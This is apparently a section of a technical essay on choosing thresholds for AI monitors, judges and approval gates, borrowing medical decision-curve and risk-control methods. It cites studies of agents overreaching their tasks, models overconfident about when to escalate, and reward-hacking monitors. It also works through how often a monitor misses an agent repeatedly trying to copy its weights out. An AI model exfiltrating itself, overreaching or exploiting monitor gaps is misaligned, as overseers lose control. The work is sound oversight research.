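ADNEX comes out ahead in every row, including those for 31% and 50%, the thresholds that did badly in the earlier table. Each row here assumes a doctor whose threshold matches how she weighs missed cancers against unnecessary operations. A doctor who thinks finding a cancer is worth 2.2 unnecessary operations should operate when the risk reaches 31%, and ADNEX will help her. The 31% threshold did badly earlier because that table assumed a doctor who valued finding a cancer at 16 unnecessary operations.

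Rousson and Zumbrunn found the same pattern in data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. When they let the threshold follow the harm–benefit ratio, their larger model beat both treating everyone and treating no one for thresholds between roughly 15% and 50%. They then fixed the cutoff at 30.6%, where the Youden index is highest. With this cutoff, the model's net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everyone or no one as the harm–benefit ratio moved away from the one the cutoff implies.

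A decision curve doesn't require anyone to settle on a single ratio. For the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues plot thresholds only up to 20%, since they can't imagine a doctor or patient who would want a higher risk than that before doing a biopsy. If a model is best across the whole range that reasonable people might choose, the disagreements within that range don't matter. (Where people dispute the range itself, the curve can't help them.)

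If the model is best in only part of the range, the curve shows who should use it. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* is a good example of reading the curve carefully.

This 2026 paper tests a model that looks for a common heart valve defect on ultrasound and reports that it beats treating everyone only at thresholds above about 23%. Below that, treating everyone is slightly better, which makes sense because the defect was common among the patients in the study. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model beats both treating everyone and treating no one at thresholds from 30% to 40%. At those thresholds, finding one case is worth about two false alarms. A doctor who would accept ten false alarms to find one case of metastasis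 needs to know the net benefit at 9%, well below that range.

### Why the peak doesn't show the best threshold

*Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) explains why a decision curve can't show which threshold is best, although people often try to read it off the curve. Drawing the curve requires only the predicted risks and who turned out to have the disease, and neither contains any information about how bad an unnecessary operation is.

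The net benefit curve nearly always peaks at the left end, because false alarms get little weight at low thresholds. ADNEX's net benefit falls steadily from 387 at the top of the table to 253 at the bottom, and a doctor who chose the threshold with the highest net benefit on the full curve would operate on everyone. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) notes that its model has the highest net benefit at low thresholds and suggests that this may make it especially valuable for finding patients early, but almost any model's curve would support the same suggestion.

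Other researchers look for the region where the model is furthest ahead of the alternatives. Vickers and colleagues have seen people argue in papers that, because a model was superior at thresholds between 30% and 40%, patients should choose the intervention if their risk is higher than that. ADNEX's lead over the better alternative is largest in the 41% row, mostly because the alternatives are poor there. The base rate is 41%, and at that threshold operating on everyone and operating on no one are both worth zero.

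The ratio of harms to benefits has to be set first because it determines the threshold. The height of the decision curve at that threshold then shows whether the model helps. Heights at different thresholds are not comparable, since each threshold weighs harms against benefits differently. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, show that decision curves are closely related to the Brier curve, which is used in machine learning and plots expected loss instead of benefit. Differences in height can be compared across thresholds on a Brier curve, and at any given threshold the same model is always better on both curves.

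A team can still use data to choose a cutoff when the scores aren't probabilities, as long as it keeps the ratio between the value of a catch and the harm of a false alarm fixed. For the earlier monitor that scored agent actions from 0 to 10, a cutoff of 5 was best when a catch was worth 50 false alarms. Its net benefit was 70 catches, compared with 55 for a cutoff of 3 and 48 for a cutoff of 8. The team can choose the cutoff with the highest net benefit because all three figures use the same ratio.

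### When an evaluator is worth using

The same comparison gives an acceptance rule for AI evaluators. Without an evaluator, a team can have humans review everything, which is roughly what Claude Code's permission prompts used to require, or it can review nothing. An evaluator is worth using if its net benefit is higher than that of either alternative.

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of cases are events, then in 10,000 cases it catches 90 of the 100 events and raises 990 false alarms. That is 11 false alarms per catch, so the judge is better than reviewing nothing only if one catch is worth more than 11 false alarms. Reviewing everything would catch the other ten events but would also raise 8,910 more false alarms, or 891 for each extra catch. The judge is therefore the best of the three options if a catch is worth between 11 and 891 false alarms. The table shows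 net benefit in catches per 10,000 cases, and reviewing nothing again scores zero throughout.

| One catch is worth | Threshold | Using the judge | Reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 16.7% | −108 | −1,880 |
| 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 40.5 | −395 |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 80.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 89.0 | 90.1 |

Before the judge looks at a case, the probability that it is an event is 1%. After a flag it is 90/1,080, or 8.3%, and after a pass it is 10/8,920, or 0.11%. The judge is useful only if the threshold for acting lies between 0.11% and 8.3%. At a threshold of 16.7%, even flagged cases aren't worth a reviewer's time, and at 0.1%, even passed cases are worth reviewing. This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule from 1980 for when to run a test.

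For any evaluator that returns a verdict, with base rate $\pi$, the condition for beating no review at all is

$$\frac{B}{H} > \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The left side is how many false alarms a catch is worth, and the right side is how many the evaluator raises per catch. METR's best monitor for reward hacking caught 87% of it while flagging 5% of harmless runs. At a 1% base rate, a catch by that monitor would have to be worth only about six false alarms. At a 0.1% base rate, a catch by the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have to be worth 111.

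A team can also use the condition to work out how good an evaluator has to be. Suppose a catch is worth five false alarms, events make up 1% of cases, and the evaluator's sensitivity is 90%. Its specificity must then be at least 95.5%. This is an acceptance cutoff, like a kappa of 0.6, but it is based on the job the evaluator has to do. The condition also shows what to improve. Raising the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would only reduce the false alarms per catch from 11 to 10, whereas raising its specificity to 99% would reduce them to 1.1.

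The usual measures are not enough to decide whether to use this judge. Its Youden index is 0.8, which sounds good, but its kappa is 0.14, which is only "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. Both numbers stay the same whether a catch is worth five false alarms or 500.

The strongest practical argument for the method is probably that a team can use it without knowing how much damage a harmful action does. To decide whether to use the judge, the team only needs to know whether preventing one harmful action is worth more than 11 wasted reviews. If a review takes two minutes, that means deciding whether to spend 22 minutes to stop one harmful action. Most teams could decide that for a deleted production database or for a badly formatted comment.

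Running an evaluator also costs something. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues ask how many cases someone would at most put through a perfect test to find one event, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. A doctor who would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one aggressive prostate cancer should subtract 0.033, which is a lot. Model judges are usually much cheaper than scans. A team that would run a perfect judge on at most 1,000 cases to find one event should subtract only 0.001. If a catch is worth 20 false alarms, this lowers the judge's net benefit from 40.5 to 30.5 catches per 10,000 cases, and the judge is still worth using.

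Djulbegovic and colleagues write that the threshold model has not spread widely in clinical practice, because its thresholds look implausible next to the ones doctors use. Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people accept this kind of calculation more readily for health programs that cover a whole population than for decisions about one patient. That objection is weaker for evaluators, because a team that sets a threshold for a monitor is choosing a policy for thousands of similar cases and should care about the average result.

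### What the calculation assumes

The formula gives the threshold as a probability, so it works only for calibrated scores. Kerr and colleagues describe a model that estimates every patient's risk at twice its true value. With a threshold of 6%, patients whose true risk was between 3% and 6% would have surgery, even though they would on average be better off without it. Whether evaluators' scores are calibrated well enough is a separate question. The judge in the example doesn't need calibrated scores because it returns only verdicts, but the calculation still needs the judge's true sensitivity and specificity and the true base rate.

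Net benefit also gives every catch the same value and every false alarm the same harm. Kerr and colleagues show how this can mislead, using two hypothetical models whose decision curves for a whole population are almost identical. The population has two groups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other 60%. In the 40% group, the net benefit is 0.202 for the first model and 0.143 for the second. In the 60% group, the second model does better, with 0.191 against 0.140 for the first. Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate curve for each group. A team whose monitor covers both file edits and bank transfers should probably plot a separate curve for each, too.

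The probability of an event must also be separate from its cost. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors often break this rule when the disease is itself the outcome that the treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The doctors then count the risk of a clot twice, as the probability of disease and as the harm of leaving it untreated. A monitor that scores how dangerous an action is, from 0 to 10, can lead to a similar mistake. A score of 7 might mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. Because the score already includes severity, a team that also sets a lower threshold for disasters counts their severity twice.

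Finally, the method assumes that cases are independent and that the harms from errors add up, so 100 false alarms are 100 times as bad as one. Wynants and colleagues note that this assumption fails in medicine when specialists have long waiting lists, because each false alarm also delays treatment for someone who needs it. Human reviewers of AI transcripts have limited time too, and once their queue is full, another false alarm can keep them from reviewing a transcript with a real problem.

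The harm from misses may not be proportional to their number. Suppose an agent tries ten times to copy its weights to an outside server, and one success is enough. A monitor with 90% sensitivity will miss one attempt in ten on average. If its misses are independent, the agent has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. If the monitor instead misses all ten attempts by one agent in ten and none by the others, the chance is only 10%. Both monitors have the same net benefit.

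## The case for fixed error limits and for parity with humans

To derive a threshold from costs, a team has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one real problem. The team may not know, its members may disagree, or it may not want to publish the answer. Two other rules don't require that answer. One limits a single kind of error, and the other requires only that the evaluator do as well as the person it replaces.

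### How risk control sets a threshold

Suppose a team wants its monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. It could collect 200 harmless transcripts and choose the threshold that flags ten of them. But because of sampling error, the rate on new transcripts would exceed 5% about half the time. Risk control is a set of statistical methods for leaving enough margin for that error.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to a monitor that checks a model's output while the model is still writing. They start with a signal, which can be any number that carries information about safety, such as a safeguard model's probability that the conversation so far is harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the signal falls below the threshold. (The signal measures safety instead of danger, so here a higher threshold flags more.)

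They then define the risk they want to bound, which for false alarms is the probability that a safe output sets off an alarm at any point. A solution with 50 steps has 50 chances to set one off, and the threshold has to allow for that.

Next comes calibration on labeled outputs that the team has held back for this purpose. For each candidate threshold, the team counts how many of the $n$ safe outputs set off an alarm. If the count is $k$ and the limit is $\epsilon$, the threshold is acceptable when

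$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

The 1 added to the top and bottom stands for the next safe output, which the formula counts in advance as a false alarm. The team picks the highest acceptable threshold because it catches the most unsafe outputs. With 199 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, up to nine may set off an alarm, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is exactly 5%. No threshold qualifies with fewer than 19 safe outputs at a 5% limit, or with fewer than 99 at a 1% limit.

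This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in expectation, meaning averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. A team with an unlucky set can still exceed 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability. The team calculates an upper confidence bound on the true false-alarm rate at each threshold and accepts the threshold only if the bound is within the limit. At 95% confidence, no more than one calibration set in 20 will produce a threshold that breaks the limit. This makes the monitor more cautious about raising alarms. With the same 199 outputs, a standard binomial bound allows only four false alarms instead of nine.

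Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on math solutions from two models, one of which solved 90% of the problems and the other 26%. The event to detect was a wrong answer, and the signal came from a separate model that scores each step of reasoning. The guarantees held for both versions, and both flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more complicated method that trains a statistical model for every step. One variant of that method exceeded its limit when that was set at 5% and at 10%.

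A limit on false alarms doesn't determine how much the monitor catches. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the generating model's own confidence in each word, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. Both monitors stay within the limit, as would one that never flags anything. In conversations where testers tried to get harmful answers out of a model, the catch rate stayed below 80% whatever the limit.

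The guarantee also requires future outputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration outputs. For a limit on false alarms, only the harmless outputs have to match, so the guarantee still holds if only the base rate changes, but not if harmless work starts to look different. A team that calibrates its monitor on coding tasks and then uses it on customer service has no guarantee until it recalibrates on new data.

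### Limits on misses

The same procedure can limit the miss rate if the team calibrates on unsafe outputs and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees such a limit. In their math test the miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but strict limits led to many false alarms, particularly for the stronger model.

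A limit on misses is more valuable than a limit on false alarms, but it is also harder to guarantee, because unsafe outputs are much harder to collect than safe ones. A 1% limit on misses requires at least 99 unsafe outputs, and if one output in 1,000 is unsafe, the team would have to label about 99,000 outputs to find that many. The team could write or provoke unsafe examples instead, but the guarantee would then cover only examples of that kind. Attackers also look for whatever the calibration set left out, which harmless users have no reason to do.

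The strictest version allows no misses at all. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared the threshold with the highest Youden index to a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score that any of the 100 harmful examples received. These counts follow from the precision and sensitivity they report:

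| Classifier | Rule | Threshold | Harmful examples caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden | 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | Zero-miss | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | Youden | 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Zero-miss | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

For the larger Llama model, the two rules choose the same threshold. For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful examples means flagging 53 more harmless ones, or about four for each harmful example caught. If 1% of real traffic were harmful, the ratio would be about 375 to one.

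The zero-miss threshold can also miss new harmful examples. By the rule above, with $k = 0$ and $n = 100$, a new harmful example from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower than all the others. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is below about 3%. Among 10,000 harmful examples, one would expect about 100 misses. In a set of that size, Kezins and colleagues found known harmful prompts with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below all three thresholds. They correctly say that the guarantee covers only the observed data.

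They also fitted a statistical model to the way each classifier represents harmful text internally, and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lies above the zero-miss threshold. It was 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2, but only 80% for Llama, the classifier that made the fewest mistakes on the test examples. (The fit for Llama was cruder, so the 20% gap may be partly an artifact.)

Because the whole threshold rests on one example, a single mislabeled prompt could also lower it a great deal.

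### Letting the judge abstain

With two thresholds, a judge can pass everything below the lower one, flag everything above the upper one and send the rest to a human. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 rule for medical tests also has two thresholds, with testing for the cases between them. They calculated both thresholds from harms and benefits, whereas risk control finds them from error limits.

MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* is a worked example from the documentation of an open-source statistics library. The judge decides whether an answer contains claims that its source doesn't support. At least 80% of the "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of the "not hallucinated" verdicts must be right, and the judge may abstain on at most 20% of answers. The software tries pairs of thresholds on the calibration data and keeps those that meet these three targets with 90% confidence.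 Three pairs qualified, and the one with the fewest abstentions was 0.40 and 0.50.

On new data, 87.3% of the "hallucinated" verdicts and 92.9% of the others were right, and the judge abstained on 8.1% of answers. A simpler method, which picked the thresholds that performed best on the calibration data, set both to 0.40 and never abstained. Its "hallucinated" verdicts were right 82.8% of the time in calibration and 80.6% on new data, which barely met the target.

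The judge's scores in this example are simulated, so the results illustrate the method but don't measure how good real judges are. The guarantee also depends on half of the answers being hallucinated. The simulated judge flags 87.5% of hallucinated answers and 12.5% of sound ones. If only 10% of answers were hallucinated, 44% of its "hallucinated" verdicts would be right, and at 1% only 7% would be. MAPIE bounds the share of *verdicts* that are wrong, whereas Schirmer and colleagues bound the share of *harmless cases* that get flagged. A team that limits wrong verdicts has to recalibrate whenever the base rate changes.

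### The ratio behind a limit

People who favor setting thresholds by expected cost reply that an error limit still implies a value for a catch, even if no one states it.

Suppose a monitor catches 70% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, which is the team's limit. With a lower threshold, it would catch 78% and flag 2%. One action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, so the lower threshold would add eight catches and 999 false alarms, or about 125 false alarms for each catch. A team that refuses the change is treating a catch as worth less than that. In general, the ratio at which the team refuses is

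$$\frac{\text{rise in false-alarm rate}}{\text{rise in sensitivity}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each false alarm, this team is declining to spend about four hours to stop one harmful action.

The implied ratio also changes with the base rate, even when the limit stays at 1% and nobody has decided that harmful actions matter less. If one action in 100 were harmful, keeping that limit would mean missing one more harmful action to avoid about 12 false alarms. The Youden index has the same defect.

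We find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but the defenders of limits have good answers. A limit sometimes describes a real constraint, as METR's 5% did for its researchers' time. If nobody is free to read the next flag, a calculation that charges the same price for every false alarm gives the wrong answer. (The ratio comes back when the team decides whether to hire another reviewer. And a limit on the *share* of harmless runs matches the reviewers' time only while the number of runs stays the same.)

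Risk control also works with any signal. The formula for the cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, but a team can bound false alarms with an uncalibrated score, as long as it has labeled cases in which to count them.

The strongest argument for a fixed error limit is that outsiders can check it. If an auditor runs the monitor on 299 fresh harmless cases and sees no false alarms, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The company and the auditor don't have to agree on how much catching an attack is worth. If a company promises a regulator that its monitor misses at most 5% of a specified kind of attack, the regulator can use a test set to show that the promise has been broken. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to minimize expected cost, because the company chose the costs.

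A team can promise the limit and also publish the ratio of false alarms to catches that it implies. Readers could then see that a 1% limit means forgoing catches that would each bring 125 false alarms, and object if they think a catch is worth that many.

### The alternative annotator test

Parity with humans sets the threshold at an error rate people already accept. A company that lets its engineers approve commands tolerates their mistakes, so a model that makes no more mistakes than they do leaves the company no worse off, and it is faster and cheaper. The threshold also adjusts to the difficulty of the task, as it did when Han and colleagues compared judges with their human experts.

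*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a formal procedure for testing parity. The model and at least three people label the same cases, usually 50 to 100. The test then leaves out one person at a time. For each case, it compares how well the model's label matches the remaining people's labels with how well the excluded person's label does. The better match wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.

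The model doesn't have to win more often than the person. It gets credit for being cheaper, in the form of a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $\rho_f$ is the share of cases that the model wins and $\rho_h$ the share that the person wins, the model beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

The winning rate is the share of people the model beats, after correcting for multiple comparisons. A model passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

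For example, suppose the model and an expert tie on 77 of 100 cases, the expert alone wins 15 and the model alone wins 8. Then $\rho_h$ is 0.92 and $\rho_f$ is 0.85, a gap of 0.07. With a tolerance of 0.2, the gap is small enough for the model to beat the expert ($p \approx 0.004$). With 0.15, the model narrowly fails after the correction, and with 0.1 it fails by a wide margin.

The tolerance matters just as much in real data. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. When they varied the tolerance for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every one failed below 0.05. They say any value can be valid if the researcher justifies it, and they list the cost of annotation mistakes as one possible reason. So this version of parity also involves a judgment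 about costs, which goes into $\varepsilon$. That number can reflect how much cheaper the model is, but not whether a miss is worse than a false alarm.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor for datasets in which different people label different cases. The test replaces one of three human labels with the model's and measures how much agreement among the three changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. In simulations with 200 cases, models that were more accurate than the humans passed 98% of the time, and less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time.

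The paper's best evidence from real data comes from a set of photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So the test works roughly as it should when people make few mistakes. Across 20 datasets, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each model.

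### Parity in grading law exams

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used the alternative annotator test on a task where experts disagree a lot. In their benchmark of German legal reasoning, *BenGER*, a model grades written solutions out of 100. To check the model's grading, three reviewers from a pool of five graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written them. The highest and lowest human grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

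The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' average grade by a mean of 10.8 points. If the grades are roughly normally distributed, the reviewers' spread of 23.9 points means that one reviewer would typically differ from the average of the other two by about 14, so the judge looks about as good as a reviewer. Its kappa with the reviewers on whether a solution should pass or fail was 0.60. A team that required a kappa above 0.6 would reject this judge, although expecting much more is probably unreasonable when the reviewers differ this much.

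Nagl and colleagues ran the alternative annotator test on six judges with a tolerance of 0.15. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each had a winning rate of 0.60 and passed. The other four scored 0.40 or lower. But with five reviewers the rate can change only in steps of 0.20, and each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 of the solutions. The 95% confidence interval for the main judge is 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the result promising but not established.

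The judge did worse on solutions written by models. With the exam task creator's grade as the reference, its winning rate was 0.60 for human-written solutions and 0.00 for model-written ones, and the other five judges' rates dropped as well. The small sample may explain part of the drop, since only 15 solutions came from models and even a good judge would struggle to pass the test on so few. But the judge's correlation with the human grades was also lower on these solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76. AI evaluators mostly assess the work of other models, so a parity result on human work may not carry over.

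### When people are a poor yardstick

Parity with humans is a weak standard if the humans perform badly. If reviewers catch 30% of harmful actions because they approve almost everything, a model that catches 35% with the same number of false alarms meets the standard but still misses about two thirds of harmful actions. Anthropic's standard for auto mode could have the same problem, since it compares a classifier with users who click through permission prompts.

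A company could also make the test easier to pass by deliberately hiring careless reviewers. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a model that was much more reliable than the human annotators passed even with a tolerance of zero. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the humans agree and to use a small tolerance when agreement is low. Omar and colleagues found that a model that labels cases at random can pass their test once human agreement falls below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance, and they recommend the test only at 0.2 or above. Neither precaution stops a model from passing when the reviewers agree on a wrong answer and the model makes the same mistake, for example because a well-written excuse fools them all.

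Rare events cause a different failure. Calderon and colleagues describe a dataset in which people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A model that always gave the top score would tie or win at least 89% of the time and pass. Something close to this happened with Mistral, one of the models they tested. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores for these summaries, but it had the highest average win rate. For the same reason, a monitor that never flags anything would pass easily if 1% of actions were harmful.

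Their fix weights each case by the inverse of its label's frequency. At a base rate of 1%, a harmful action counts 99 times as much as a harmless one. The Youden index uses the same weighting, and using it in the test means assuming that a catch is worth 99 false alarms.

Parity can also be too strict a standard. Suppose an expert recognizes 90% of harmful actions but has time to read only 2% of transcripts, chosen at random. The expert would catch about 1.8% of the harmful actions. A model that recognizes 60% and reads every transcript would catch 60%, yet it would fail a case-by-case comparison with the expert. It is more useful to compare the model with what the team would do without it, which here means leaving 98% of transcripts unread.

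Finally, people and models may make different kinds of mistakes. Here are two invented reviewers of the same 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 70 | 80 |
| False alarms | 198 | 594 |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 93.9% |
| Youden index | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The person has higher accuracy, but the model has a higher Youden index. The model makes ten more catches and raises 396 more false alarms, so replacing the person is an improvement only if a catch is worth more than about 40 false alarms. If the model had done better on both kinds of error, the team could have switched without knowing how many false alarms a catch is worth.

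## When an agent may act without approval

Unlike a grader, an autonomy gate can send a decision to a person before the agent acts. This takes the person's time, and it helps only if the person catches mistakes the agent would otherwise make.

### When asking is worth the interruption

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that has made a prediction and must either act on it or pass the decision to a human. The agent is right with probability $p$. Asking costs $c_a$, mostly in the human's time, and an error costs $c_e$. Acting on a correct prediction costs nothing, so the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,c_e$. Asking always costs $c_a$, because they assume that the human gets every answer right. The agent should act when $(1-p)\,c_e$ is less than $c_a$, or

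$$p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should act when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If an error costs 100 times as much, it needs to be 99% sure. This is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, stated as the probability of being right instead of the probability of an error, so a higher threshold means that the agent asks more often. (One sentence in the paper's introduction has this the wrong way round, but the formulas and results are consistent.)

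An agent that misjudges $p$, its chance of being right, in effect applies the wrong threshold. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that overestimates $p$ by ten percentage points will act whenever the true value is above 65%. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the expected cost of acting at 65% is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times the cost of asking.

### The thresholds models already use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice when nobody tells them the costs. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. The correct answers came from records of what people actually did.

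Each scenario came with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the hints to measure how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column below shows how many interruptions would have to be as bad as one error for each threshold to be right.

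| Model | Implicit threshold | An error would have to cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 interruptions |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no cost is high enough |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no cost is high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that, going by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The lines are rough because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

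None of the thresholds below 100% is necessarily a mistake, because the models were given no costs. But a company that replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini cuts the implied cost of an error from 11 interruptions to two, probably without noticing. A model's size doesn't predict how readily it asks for approval. The larger Qwen model asks more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini asks much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. These are no longer leading models, so the spread between them matters more than any one figure.

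DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model then escalated as often as it had with hints of 90% accuracy, they took its estimate to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

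Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate (80%) was close to its accuracy (78%), but in single conditions the estimate was as much as 38 points too low (on loans) and 27 points too high (on toxic comments). The method infers a model's beliefs from its behavior, so "overconfident" may be too strong for some of these cases. A model might escalate less without a hint only because nothing in the prompt mentions uncertainty.

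### Telling a model what errors cost

The obvious remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, then counted how often each model's choice matched the 75% threshold implied by those costs.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
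| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely improved Qwen's choices unless it could also reason first. With both stated costs and reasoning, it still chose wrongly about a fifth of the time.

Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The trained model made almost every choice correctly at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film task, which it was not trained on.

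This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint supplied the accuracy figure, which is the hard part to estimate. Without hints, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. On the two tasks tested this way, it still chose correctly about 84% of the time, mostly because the right choice is obvious when the cost ratio is very high or very low. At a ratio of four, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. A coding agent deciding whether to delete a directory likewise isn't given the probability that the user wants it deleted.

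### Reviewers who miss errors

The formula also assumes a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share $m$ of the agent's errors, but never rejects a correct action. Asking now costs $c_a$ plus the expected cost of the errors that get past the reviewer, $(1-p)\,m\,c_e$. The agent should act when

$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_a + (1-p)\,m\,c_e$$

which gives

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{(1-m)\,c_e}$$

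The worse the reviewer is at catching errors, the lower the threshold for acting without approval, and the less often the agent should ask. A careless reviewer lets through errors that the agent would also have made without asking, and a prompt that the reviewer approves without reading only adds a delay.

| Share of errors the reviewer misses | Error costs 4 interruptions | 100 interruptions | 1,000 interruptions |
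|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 58% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 86% | never ask | 92.9% | 99.3% |

The two higher miss rates come from experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents tried to do more than their task required, and participants with ordinary human-in-the-loop prompts approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. The 86% figure comes from an Anthropic trial discussed below.

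A poor reviewer also makes blocking the better choice more often. Suppose asking costs 1, blocking a harmless action costs 3 because the agent has to find another way, and letting a harmful action through costs 100. If the action is harmful with probability $r$ and the reviewer misses a fraction $m$ of harmful actions, the expected costs are $100r$ for letting it through, $1 + 100mr$ for asking and $3(1-r)$ for blocking. With a perfect reviewer, the gate should let the action through when $r$ is below 1%, ask between 1% and 67%, and block above that. If the reviewer misses 40% of harmful actions, the gate should ask only between 1.7% and 4.7%. If the reviewer misses 86%, the gate should never ask and should block when $r$ is above 2.9%.

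### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent can also ask another model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzes a small "junior" model that can hand its task to a larger "senior" one. The senior answers correctly with probability $q$, so handing over costs $c_a + (1-q)\,c_e$. Once the junior has finished its answer, it should hand over if its probability of being right is below

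$$q - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If the senior is perfect, $q$ is 1 and this is the threshold from *Act or Escalate?*. The formulas make different assumptions about an imperfect helper. Shaikh's senior starts the task again and is equally likely to fail on every task, whereas the reviewer in the formula with $m$ can fail only by missing an error the agent made.

Shaikh's own test suggests that the second assumption is closer to the truth. A junior coding model with 1.5 billion parameters and a senior one with 7 billion tried 257 programming tasks. The junior failed 97 tasks, and the senior solved 54 of those, so $m$ was 44%. Of the 160 tasks the junior solved, the senior failed only six. A constant $q$ of 81% ignores this difference. If handing over costs 5% as much as an error, the threshold is 76% with the constant $q$ and 85% with the two separate success rates.

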